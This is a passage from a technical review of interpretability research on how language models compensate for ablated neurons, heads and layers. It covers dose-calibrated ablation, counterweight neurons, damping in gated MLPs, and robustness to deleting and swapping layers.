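They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in one fact. In each model, one or two neurons, the core, accounted for 53–57% of the gap between the logits for "true" and "false". Suppose a core neuron has the value a on a statement and a′ on its partner. If m is the midpoint between the two and an experimenter sets the neuron to v, the dose is

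λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. If the neuron is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, setting it to 2 is a dose of 0, and setting it to 0, as in zero ablation, is a dose of −2. In this example, zero ablation pushes the neuron past its value for the opposite answer, which does more than remove the signal.

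Mean ablation has a similar problem. If the neuron's average is 2, mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for this pair but −5 for a pair with the values 2.6 and 2.4. In resample ablation, the dose depends on the other text, because a text with the same answer changes almost nothing and one with the opposite answer reverses the signal. Some of the variation in measured self-repair may therefore come from unequal doses. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on the general text that Rushing and Nanda used, where a token has no natural partner.

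Ahmad and colleagues measured how much each of 81 later neurons and similar small units contributed to the correct answer at different doses. For 68 of them, the contribution followed a line with a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for the other 16. One counterweight in Gemma-2-9B changes the gap on true statements by about −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 at dose 0 and +0.40 at dose −1. An experimenter who compared only the first and last values could conclude that the neuron had started acting as a backup.

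The lines, fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1, also predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Curves through the same points predicted them better, so the responses are smooth but not exactly linear. The responses level off beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units. They also note that their results don't rule out components that are inactive in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

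In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, rescaling by normalization explained at most 4.5% of the change in the units they checked, far less than the 30% Rushing and Nanda found. Part of the difference is probably due to the choice of measure, since Ahmad and colleagues measured a gap between logits, which rescaling barely changes. Also, swapping a neuron's value for its partner's does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

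### The indirect-object test

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the test on a well-studied task in GPT-2 small. Given a text such as "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to", the model has to predict "Anna". Wang and colleagues had found the heads responsible, including two in layer 9 that copy the right name to the output and several in later layers that seemed to take over when these two were missing. In the dose experiment, Ahmad and colleagues treated the two copying heads as the core and measured ten later heads from the published circuit.

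Seven of the ten heads followed the line, all with negative slopes. Five were heads that Wang and colleagues had classified as backups, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, about seven times the next largest. Of the other three heads, two barely responded. The third had a curved response that became nearly straight when the experimenters also controlled the copy-suppression head, through which it received much of its signal.

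A head with a negative slope may still have raised the correct name's logit in the intact model. For example, it could add 0.3 normally and 0.4 when the core is weaker, which would fit the everyday meaning of a backup. The experiment shows that the response changes gradually, without a threshold at which the head switches on. The count of seven also depends somewhat on which doses are included. Without the measurement at dose +1, two of the ten heads no longer qualified, and one earlier head that the core cannot influence did qualify.

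### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

Whole layers can also oppose each other. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine between what one layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. It averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2 or Phi, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. If both outputs are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of the first one's output. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The opposition was absent early in pretraining and grew as training continued.

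They then scaled one layer's output up or down before the next layer read it. The next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion, and when they removed the output, the next layer wrote slightly in its direction. This resembles the first row of the table above more than the second. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer writes candidate features and the next one, with more context, removes the wrong ones. As evidence, they cite the next layer's Jacobian, which almost fully cancels some directions of the previous output and strengthens others, but they did not test the idea directly.

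*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) gives a simpler explanation for models with gated MLPs. A gated neuron multiplies the value it reads by a gate. The common gate functions are slightly negative when their input is below zero. With SiLU, for example, an input of +1 gives 0.73 and an input of −1 gives −0.27. A neuron that writes along the direction it reads therefore strengthens that direction when its gate is open and weakens it when the gate is closed. Between 62% and 83% of the gates are closed at any token, so a gated MLP weakens the average direction it reads. In the ten gated models tested, the MLP wrote against an average direction by 15–46% of that direction's size.

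To test this, they removed the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input. The MLP still wrote somewhat along that output, which explains the positive cosine seen by Patrawala and colleagues without assuming a repair mechanism. When the output was present, the MLP wrote less along it. During the training of OLMo-1B, this damping grew from 0.004 to 0.304 of the previous output's size, while the part written even without the output stayed between 0.120 and 0.175. The layers began to oppose each other once the damping exceeded that part.

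Dam and Gopalakrishnan also continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gate function. The average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, whereas it was −0.170 after the same training with the original gates. Removing the negative part raised the loss by 0.165. But small models trained from scratch without it had only 32% of the usual damping, and their loss was indistinguishable from that of ordinary models, so good predictions don't seem to require strong damping of this kind.

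### Deleting and swapping layers

Deleting a layer creates an error as large as the layer's entire output. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without further training, and models with more layers were more robust.

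The first layer was the exception, since deleting it or swapping it with the second left the model with nearly useless predictions spread over many tokens. Lad and colleagues regard this layer as an extension of the embedding and say that without it the rest of the network receives unfamiliar input. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions mostly unchanged. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had already found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

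In the middle layers, a swap did less damage than a deletion. The error recursion explains why. If two neighbouring layers write f₁ and f₂, and J₁ and J₂ are their Jacobians without the skip path, deleting the first layer causes an error of about

−(f₁ + J₂f₁)

after the second, while swapping them causes an error of about

J₁f₂ − J₂f₁

Swapping two neighbouring layers keeps both of their outputs and changes only how the layers respond to each other. Suppose the outputs f₁ and f₂ are perpendicular and have length 1, and whichever layer runs second cancels 30% of what the other wrote. Deleting the first layer then causes an error of length 0.7, while swapping the two causes an error of length 0.42. Robustness to swapping therefore suggests that neighbouring layers depend only moderately on each other, but it doesn't show that later layers repair errors.

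Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B and recorded how much the output of every later layer changed, relative to its normal size. They took the largest change over all tokens and prompts. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the later layers' outputs considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. Layers in the second half still mattered about as much as those in the first half for the prediction at the current token, but they hardly mattered for later tokens, except for a few layers near the very end.

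So an error in the second half of this model reaches the output mostly through the skip path, and later layers do little to amplify or repair it. This seems to conflict with the strong compensation that McGrath and colleagues found in the second half of Chinchilla. But restoring one logit may take only a small change in the outputs of later layers, and Csordás and colleagues measured the size of the total change in those outputs. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

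### Whether compensation absorbs errors

Self-repair shows that an error's total effect on the output can be much smaller than its direct effect. It is weaker evidence that later layers remove errors, because a component that cancels part of a direction also shrinks the useful signal along it. Suppose a feature in the residual stream has size 5 and an error along the same direction has size 1. A layer that cancels 30% of this direction leaves 3.5 and 0.7, so the feature is still five times as large as the error. The thresholds in theoretical constructions for superposition would instead remove the error and restore the feature to its full size.

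Damping could still separate errors from signals if it were stronger for errors. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's comparison is a rough test of this. They measured how strongly an MLP opposes the previous layer's output at the same token and that layer's output from a different token, which is out of place and so resembles an error. In all ten gated models, the MLP opposed the output from the other token more. But in most of them it also opposed the correct output about as strongly as a random direction, so the damping can't be very selective. They measured one MLP at a time, though, and small differences might add up over many layers.

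As with the steering vector in *Detecting the Disturbance*, a layer can damp an error along one direction without shrinking the whole error, because it may write more in other directions. If a layer cancels 30% of an error along the error's own direction, the whole error shrinks only if the layer's total response is shorter than about 0.77 times the length of the error.

Damping makes old errors matter less than new ones. If each layer cancels 30% of the existing signal and nothing restores it, only about 3% of an error's original part is left after ten layers, but an old feature that no layer writes again shrinks just as much. A model can learn to write such features strongly enough to allow for the loss, or to write them again later. It can't do this for a feature that a transcoder has left out, so damping won't bring the missing feature back.

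Damping may also be hard to reproduce in a replacement model. In gated MLPs, it is the sum of small contributions from thousands of neurons with closed gates, while a transcoder typically uses only tens of features per token. A transcoder could therefore match an MLP's output closely and still lack most of its damping, so errors from earlier layers would persist longer in the replacement model than in the original. Measuring the average damping of a transcoder and of the MLP it replaces would show how much of the gap between the two models comes from missing damping.
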